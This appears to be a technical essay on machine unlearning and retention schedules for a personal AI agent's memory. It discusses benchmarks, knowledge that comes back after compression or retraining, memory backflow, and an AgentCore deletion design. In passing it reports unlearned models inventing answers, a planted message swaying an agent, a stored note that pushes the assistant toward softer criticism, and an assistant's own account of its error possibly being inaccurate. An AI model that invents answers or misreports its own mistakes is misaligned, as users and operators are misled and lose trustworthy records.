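TOFU measures forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with one trained only on the authors that the unlearned model should still know. The unlearned model usually passes if a statistical test gives a p-value above 0.05. This means the test found no clear difference between the two models, but a test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

MUSE, a later benchmark, uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether the model repeats the text, answers questions about it, or reveals that it was trained on the text. It also checks whether the model keeps its other abilities and can handle large or repeated deletions.

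A low score can have causes other than forgetting. When Lin and colleagues gave the unlearned Qwen models a search tool, the models left between 24% and 58% of answers blank, which also lowered their scores on the authors they were meant to remember. The unlearned models also tended to invent an answer instead of declining. An assistant that invents the 9th as the date of the user's surgery would pass a test that only checks whether it still gives the 14th, but the user would be worse off than before.

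Unlearning can expose the person who asked for their data to be removed. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* cites an analysis in which comparing a model's answers before and after unlearning revealed more about whose data it was trained on than the original model did alone. An operator can reduce this risk by withdrawing the old version and handling deletions in batches.

In 2024, several groups showed that models often retained knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues compressed unlearned models by storing each weight with only four bits, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. When the unlearning method was designed to protect the model's other abilities, models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after. This was probably because unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding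 undid the change.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had been trained to forget a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Shengyuan Hu and colleagues found that retraining on even loosely related text could bring knowledge back.

Later work hasn't removed this doubt. Yu and colleagues cite three analyses from 2025 that found the usual tests misleading or inconclusive. Lin and colleagues, whose benchmark is from October 2026, write that their scores don't show that the information is gone from the weights or would resist deliberate extraction. For now, approximate unlearning can make a fact less likely to resurface, but an operator shouldn't describe it to a user as deletion. The operator should at least test the compressed version it will run, and test a copy again after briefly retraining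 it on related text.

### Why the order of training matters

Approximate methods have a further problem, which Yu and colleagues demonstrated first in a simple case. They took a linear model with more parameters than it needs to fit its data, and trained one copy on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A. Both copies then unlearned the same records by gradient ascent. After *t* steps, the difference between their weights is:

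(I + M)^t × (difference at the start), with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

Here X holds the *k* records to forget, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by I + M never shrinks the difference, and it enlarges the part those records can affect. The distance between the two models' predictions eventually grows at least as fast as (1 + ρ)^(2t), where t is the number of steps and ρ is a positive number that depends on the records and the step size. If ρ is 0.05, this factor is about 130 after 50 steps. The two copies therefore can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

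The proof does not show whether stopping early would help, because gradient ascent drives even a single model away from any target if it runs for long enough. Yu and colleagues therefore also tested the first few steps of unlearning on language models. They trained five models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets, and varied only when each model learned to refuse unsafe requests. They then made the models unlearn those refusals with gradient ascent, NPO and a simpler version of NPO.

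The models diverged within a few steps. For the two largest, the effect of unlearning on maths accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of training. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. (Yu and colleagues mention one exception, but their table of scores has two.) With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, the log-probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last.

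Training order also affected whether forgetting extended beyond the specific wording that was unlearned. In a smaller experiment, a model learned two wordings of the same unsafe answer and then unlearned one. The other wording became less likely in only two of six training orders.

The pattern may differ for personal data, since a fact such as a surgery date may not behave like a habit such as refusing. If it does hold, it is a problem for an agent that trains on each week's conversations, because a user who regrets a message will often ask for its removal soon after sending it, when the model is slowest to forget.

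Yu and colleagues conclude that when a model is trained in stages, no unlearning method can match a retrained model if it uses only the data to be forgotten and works without knowledge of the training history. This result does not apply to SISA because it prepares for deletion during training.

### How the fact comes back

An agent's weights and memory store can each restore what the operator removed from the other. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) calls this backflow. If a note about the surgery survives in the memory store, the agent can repeat it in a conversation, and training on that conversation can put the fact back into the weights. If the weights still hold the fact, the model may produce it in an answer, and the agent may save it as a new note.

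Synchronized backflow unlearning cleans the memory store first. It blocks retrieval of the deleted records and traces their lineage to remove whatever was derived from them. It then trains the model to match an untrained model's near-random predictions on the questions to be forgotten, while training normally on the data to keep. Cleaning the memory first prevents the model from relearning the deleted facts from retrieved notes during this training.

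Wang and colleagues tested the method on medical exam questions, using an 8-billion-parameter medical model. The last column shows how well an attack guesses whether a question was in the training data, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

| What they cleaned | Accuracy on 100 forgotten questions | Accuracy on other questions | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
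| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Most of the forgetting came from changing the weights. Adding the memory step lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points more, which is within the variation between runs, but it made the attack less successful. Exam questions are also a poor substitute for personal data, because a model with good medical knowledge can answer many questions it has never seen, but it can't work out a patient's surgery date from that knowledge. The blocklist stores the identifiers of deleted memories, so it would miss the same information if the agent wrote it again in a new note, which would get a new identifier.

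Lin and colleagues also looked for backflow. Connecting a Mem0 memory store to their unlearned models raised the scores on the forgotten authors in five of six cases. The largest rise was from 16.8 to 30.1, for Qwen after KL minimisation. They attribute this to memory restoring access to the answers, but a caption in the paper indicates that the store held no record of the forgotten authors. If so, the extra context may have revived suppressed knowledge, or the models may have copied the style of other stored answers, which would also raise a score based on shared words.

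Tools are a third route by which a model can recover unlearned information. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) compares unlearned models with and without external tools, and proposes a second stage of training aimed at tool use. A search can restore what unlearning removed about a published book, whereas the risk for a private message comes mainly from tools that can open the user's own email or files.

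### Keeping the facts in a database

A model doesn't need to unlearn a fact it never stored. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes limited memory language models, which are trained to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them, so deleting a fact means deleting its database entries. On TOFU, this achieved forgetting with no loss of other abilities, whereas NPO caused some loss. A newer design, *Co-LMLM* (2026), also passed TOFU's test without losing usefulness.

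In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested where a model gets an answer that it still gives after the fact is deleted from its database. They questioned a limited memory language model with the full database, with a fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups switched off. With lookups off, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 deletions.

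With lookups on, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases with the original database, and in up to 13.6% with databases built to be difficult. Almost all of these answers came from neighbouring entries. For example, with the entry for the capital of the United States deleted, the model found "Washington, D.C." in the entry for the seat of government.

With nothing deleted, the model answered only about a third of the questions on that database correctly, so the 13.6% it still answered correctly after deletion is about 40% of its original score. The solution is to delete related entries as well, which takes the same work as in any other memory store. Raeesi and Roed tested a single model with 382 million parameters, much smaller than a current assistant, and asked it ordinary questions rather than trying to force the information out.

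### When the agent is supposed to learn

This evidence supports keeping personal facts out of the weights, but much current research aims to put more of an agent's experience into them. A model that relies on notes has to find the right note every time and use context to read it. Notes also suit facts better than skills, which may take many examples to learn.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model alternate between active periods, when it takes in new information, and "sleep", when it moves that information into its long-term weights. In the first stage of sleep, the model activates new parameters and trains them to reproduce what its faster-changing parts have learned. In the second, called dreaming, it generates its own practice material and trains on it. Anthropic's dreaming, by contrast, only rewrites stored notes. The paper reports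 good results on learning new facts and on continual learning. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which announced the work in October 2026, presents it as a way for deployed models to keep learning without losing what they already know.

Each of these steps makes deletion harder. A remark about surgery could pass from one part of the network to another and reappear in the practice material, so the operator would have to trace and remove the generated text as well as remove the original transcript from the training data. Transfers between parts of the network also conflict with SISA, which can limit retraining to one shard only because its models never exchange anything. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) tries to let one model both keep learning and unlearn by giving different connections different roles.

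As an alternative to notes or one set of weights for everybody, the operator can train a separate adapter for each user. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works alongside an unchanged base model.

| Where the agent's learning goes | What deleting one message takes |
|---|---|
| Notes or a database | Deleting the entries and everything derived from them |
| An adapter for each user | Retraining that user's adapter without the message, or deleting it |
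| Shared weights, trained in shards | Retraining one shard |
| Shared weights, trained on everything together | Full retraining, or approximate unlearning with no reliable proof |

Personal facts belong in the first row, where the user can also read and correct them. An adapter suits habits that are hard to write down, such as how a user likes her reports organised, but its training text should leave out names, health information and details about other people. Skills that help everyone, such as how to query an unfamiliar database, belong in the shared weights. The operator can often teach these skills from invented examples or from conversations users have agreed to contribute.

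Filtering will miss some personal details, so the operator should also delay training on new conversations, for example by 30 days. A user who regrets a message can then have it deleted before the model is trained on it. The agent will learn more slowly, but in the meantime it can keep what it needs in its notes.

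## Weighing the reasons: a retention schedule for one assistant

Suppose a woman in Leeds has used the same personal assistant for 14 months. It books her travel, pays her bills and collects research for her job. It has never deleted anything, and its memory now includes the ten items below.

For each item, the schedule lists what happens and who can order it. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* (October 2026) similarly analyzes each memory operation by who decides on it, which component carries it out and how it can fail. Where the last column reads "for 30 days", the system moves the memory to a holding area that the agent can't search, then purges it after 30 days.

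| Memory | Action | Trigger | Time limit | Who decides | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic to penicillin | Keep, exempt from decay | Yearly review, or news from a doctor | None | The user | Yes |
| Dentist appointment on 4 March | Delete | The date passes | 7 days afterwards | A fixed rule | For 30 days |
| Works at Northgate Bank | Mark as superseded, with dates | She confirms a new job | Review after her 2025–26 tax return | The assistant proposes, she confirms | Yes |
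| Prefers the cheapest option | Limit to flights, and remove from preloaded memory | It affects an unrelated task | Review after 6 months | The assistant proposes, she confirms | Yes |
| A friend's diagnosis | Purge | The operator finds it | At once | The operator | No |
| Door code for a holiday flat | Purge | The stay ends | 24 hours | A fixed rule | No |
| Use only peer-reviewed papers | Retire | She sees what the rule excludes | Review every 3 months | The user | Yes |
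| Dislikes disagreement | Delete, and block rewriting | An audit finds it | At once | The operator, who tells her | For 30 days |
| Confirm every payment | Keep word for word | A request in settings | None | The user | Yes |
| Raw transcripts | Purge | Age | 90 days, or longer for an open dispute | The user, within legal limits | No |

### The less obvious decisions

The assistant wrote "dislikes disagreement" the week its user moved house, after she told it, "I don't have the energy to argue about this tonight." If she does want gentler criticism, she can ask for it, and the assistant can store the request in her own words.

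The user mentioned her friend Sam's diagnosis while asking for help with a card. The assistant can keep the reminder she asked for, "Call Sam on Sundays", without keeping the diagnosis that prompted it.

The first deletion will remove about eleven months of transcripts in one night, so the operator should check the notes against them beforehand. The time limit also has to cover copies made for training. Anthropic, for example, removes a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days, but if a user allows training on her chats, it may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years.

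### An order for settling conflicts

For most of the ten memories, the reasons point the same way. Nobody gains from keeping the door code after the holiday. When the reasons conflict, the operator can take them in this order:

1. Legal duty, whether to erase or to keep
2. Protection against serious harm
3. The user's explicit wish
4. Usefulness

A lower-ranked reason applies only when the higher ones leave the question open. Legal duty comes first because neither the user nor the operator can waive it. Serious harm comes before the user's wish because she can delete a memory later but may not be able to reverse an injury. Usefulness comes last because the company has to guess at it and may profit from keeping the data.

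Under this order, the assistant keeps the allergy note despite almost never using it. It deletes Sam's diagnosis even if the user would like it to remember, because the user can't waive Sam's privacy rights.

### When she asks to delete the payment rule

One evening she writes, "Stop asking me about every payment. Delete that rule."

Privacy law doesn't settle this. An erasure request could cover the sentence in which she set the rule, but it wouldn't oblige the assistant to start paying without asking. Serious harm is the next reason to weigh, and the rule protects her from false invoices, so the order of reasons favours keeping it. But she made the rule herself and is mostly spending her own money, so a flat refusal to drop it would be a poor answer.

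The assistant should find out what bothers her. Suppose it asks her to confirm 40 payments a month, and 34 of them are for less than £50 to companies she has paid before. Exempting those 34 would remove 85% of the questions, and the assistant would still ask about new payees and changed bank details, where fraud is more likely.

As with any pinned rule, she should make the change on a settings page, not in the chat. The new permission should lapse after three months unless she renews it.

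If she still wants no confirmations, the assistant should explain the risk, offer a monthly spending limit, and then stop asking for confirmation on her own account. It should keep asking on the account she shares with her partner, who hasn't agreed to the risk. The system should keep the old rule, dated and marked as superseded. If a payment goes wrong in May, she and the operator will need to know which rule was in force.

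### When deletion would remove evidence of a mistake

Suppose the assistant ignored the payment rule in September and sent £640 to a supplier's old bank account. She notices 84 days later. The transcript showing that the assistant never asked her will expire in six days, and it also contains Sam's diagnosis.

If she may claim the money back, the operator can rely on the legal exception for claims. It should pause expiry for her request, the payment record and the messages around them. It should also give her a copy, leave out the diagnosis, and let the rest of the conversation expire. The team that built the payment feature shouldn't choose what to keep, because the record may show its own mistake. The assistant shouldn't choose either, because its account of what went wrong may be inaccurate.

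She might instead want everything deleted and make no claim. The operator still has to fix the fault before it affects other users, but a description such as "paid without confirmation after compaction dropped the rule" is enough for that. The operator can record this without her details and then delete the conversation.

A version history can preserve some evidence for a limited time. On Anthropic's hosted agent service, deleting a memory leaves its earlier versions in place, and a developer can undo a change by writing an old version back. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer, so the relevant version may be gone after 84 days.

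Developers can also redact a version, which removes its text and file path but keeps the record of who changed the memory and when. The redacted entry could prove that the agent changed the payment rule on 9 September, but not what the rule had been. The operator should therefore export anything needed for a dispute before redacting.

### Where a fixed order goes wrong

Suppose she asks the assistant to delete the allergy note because a relative sometimes uses her account. Forgetting a drug allergy could do serious harm, and preventing harm ranks above her wish, so the assistant would keep a medical fact about an adult against her will. In the UK she could withdraw her consent and rely on the law, which ranks above preventing harm, but a user in a country without that right couldn't.

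Any strict ranking can go wrong like this, because a weak reason on a higher level overrides a strong one below it. "Serious harm" is also so vague that an operator could claim it applies to any deletion it finds inconvenient.

If the assistant weighed each case on its merits instead of following a schedule, stored notes could distort its judgment, and an attacker could use a planted message to argue for whatever result they wanted. Users also couldn't predict what would happen to their data.

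The second level would be better split in two. Preventing serious harm to other people would still outrank the user's wishes. Preventing serious harm to the user herself would outrank usefulness and automatic expiry, but she could override it once the assistant had explained the danger. She could then delete the allergy note, which would never expire automatically. The split also explains why she can drop payment confirmations for her own account but not for the shared one.

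Someone still has to decide which harms count as serious. The operator can do this in advance and publish the list, so users can object before it affects them.

### Running the schedule on Amazon's AgentCore

AgentCore is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform for running agents. Its memory holds raw events, which make up the transcripts, and long-term records, which a language model extracts from those events. An AWS guide, reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, describes a program that manages the long-term records. AWS had seen a support agent treat a billing dispute as active four months after it was settled.

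The program runs every night at 2 a.m. UTC:

1. It deletes records older than a set limit, 90 days by default.
2. It gives the remaining records a decay score based on their age and use.
3. A language model merges low-scoring records in batches of ten. The program saves the merged text and deletes the originals.
4. It logs how many records it processed, merged and deleted.

About eleven months ago, this program's default limit would have deleted an allergy note from the user's first week. The guide recommends a limit of 30 to 60 days for summaries, 6 to 12 months for facts, and possibly no limit for learned procedures, but the sample code applies one limit to all types of memory. Even 12 months would be too short for the allergy note.

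The program has two other weaknesses that a developer could easily miss. Merging records restarts their retention period, because the merged text is a new record with a new creation date. A detail merged on day 85 can last until day 175, or longer if the program merges it again. The decay score counts the times the agent fetched a record by its identifier but not the times it found the record by searching, so a note that the agent often finds by searching can look unused.

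For a personal assistant, the guide suggests starting with just the time limit and an erasure procedure, which makes sense for a store this small. The guide states that AgentCore has no automatic expiry for these records, but AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* list one from October 2026, so the developer no longer has to program the time limit.

AgentCore leaves exemptions, and much of the rest, to the developer. Developers can attach labels that pass through extraction and merging unchanged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026). A "safety" label could mark the allergy, and a date label could preserve a memory's original date, but the developer has to write a deletion program that checks them. Labels come from the raw event, so if the user mentions her allergy and the door code in one message,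 both records get the same label unless the developer splits the message first.

Replacing facts takes more work. Under the default instructions for storing facts in AWS's *How it works*, the model adds a contradicting fact as a new memory and has no way to delete the old one. The store would then contain both her new employer and Northgate Bank, with nothing to show that the older job had ended. The default instructions for preferences also cover ones the user only implied, so "prefers the cheapest option" can get into a store. Developers can rewrite both sets of instructions.

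AgentCore deletes records permanently, according to AWS's *delete_memory_record*, so the developer also has to provide any way to undo a deletion. The holding area in this schedule would have to be a separate store, or a label that hides a record from searches until its 30 days are up.

Raw events have their own retention limit of 1 to 365 days, according to AWS's *Memory*, so the first two months of this user's transcripts would already be gone. But AWS's *Use short-term memory* warns that deleting an event doesn't remove the long-term records made from it. The guide's sample code for erasure requests deletes a user's long-term records but not the raw events.

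A developer can send a message straight for extraction without storing the raw text, an option AWS introduced in 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory*). But nobody could then check a doubtful record against what the user wrote.

The "who decides" column needs access rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) describes policies that allow or deny particular memory operations for each caller. The developer could let the agent read and add records but allow only the settings page to delete the payment rule.

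The guide also includes a test in which the agent answers the same questions before and after the nightly run. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the agent passes if the later score reaches a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.60, an answer that fell from 0.95 to 0.61 would pass, so the developer should also limit how far a score may drop. The two sample questions cover programming languages and a past project. This assistant needs others, such as a request to fill in a clinic's allergy form.

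### What to count each month

AgentCore's default metrics won't show whether the schedule is working. AWS's *AgentCore generate memory observability data* lists counts of new memories, errors and requests, but no count of deletions or outdated records. Developers can count deletions from the stream of notices AgentCore sends when a record is created, updated or deleted, as Classmethod's *[Update] I tried delivering Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory long-term memory events* explains. They have to collect most of the other readings themselves.

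| What to count | Sign of too much forgetting | Sign of too little |
|---|---|---|
| Times the user repeats something she has already told the assistant | Rises | |
| Times she corrects an outdated fact | | Rises |
| Deleted memories that she restores | Rises | |
| Memories past their time limit | | Any |
| Missing safety facts and standing rules | Any | |
| Wrong answers in the probe audit | Rise when the agent loses a standing rule | Higher with memory than without |
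| Size of the store and search time | Store shrinks while use stays steady | Both keep growing |

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Optimizing production agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Observability* recommends keeping search time under 200 milliseconds. It also gives example size limits, such as 100 preferences and 500 facts in each section of the store. A slow search can have causes other than the store's size, so it is a reason to inspect the store before deleting anything.

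When the user repeats a fact, it also needs to be checked against the store. Suppose she repeats five facts in a month and three are still stored. The search failed to find those three, and keeping memories longer would only give it more to search through. The other two are no longer stored, which suggests the schedule may be deleting facts too soon.

Each month, the operator can also repeat the comparison with a memory-wiped copy. Lorica recommends tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. If the assistant does no better than the copy on familiar work, it may have deleted notes it needed, or outdated notes may be offsetting the benefit of the good ones. The counts of repeated and corrected facts help distinguish these two causes.

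### Trying a change before making it permanent

Suppose the operator wants to cut the limit for notes about one-off errands from 90 days to 30. It can test the change on many users while every deletion is still reversible:

1. List what the new rule would delete. A reviewer reads a sample, plus every item with a safety label.
2. For half of the users, move those notes to the holding area for 60 days. Leave the other half on the old rule.
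3. Run each of the agent's searches on the holding area as well, without showing the agent the results. Count how many held notes would have helped.
4. Compare how often the two groups repeat themselves and correct the assistant.
5. Restore everything if a safety fact turns up in the holding area, or if more than 2% of the held notes would have helped. Otherwise, purge them.

The operator should choose the 2% limit before the trial starts. One user's notes are too few to test it. If none of 40 held notes would have helped, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. With 300 notes, that upper bound falls to about 1%.

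The holding area has to be designed into the system. When a company on Claude's Enterprise plan shortens its retention period, a background process may take several days to delete the expired data, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on that delay to reverse the change.

The door code, Sam's diagnosis and anything the user has asked to delete shouldn't go into the holding area, because keeping them for another 60 days would defeat the purpose of deleting them. The operator should test these deletions with invented secrets.

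A 60-day trial also can't show that rarely needed information is safe to delete. If the user needs her allergy note once in two years, there is about an 8% chance that she will need it during the trial. The operator should therefore give the assistant a clinic form to fill in before it purges anything.
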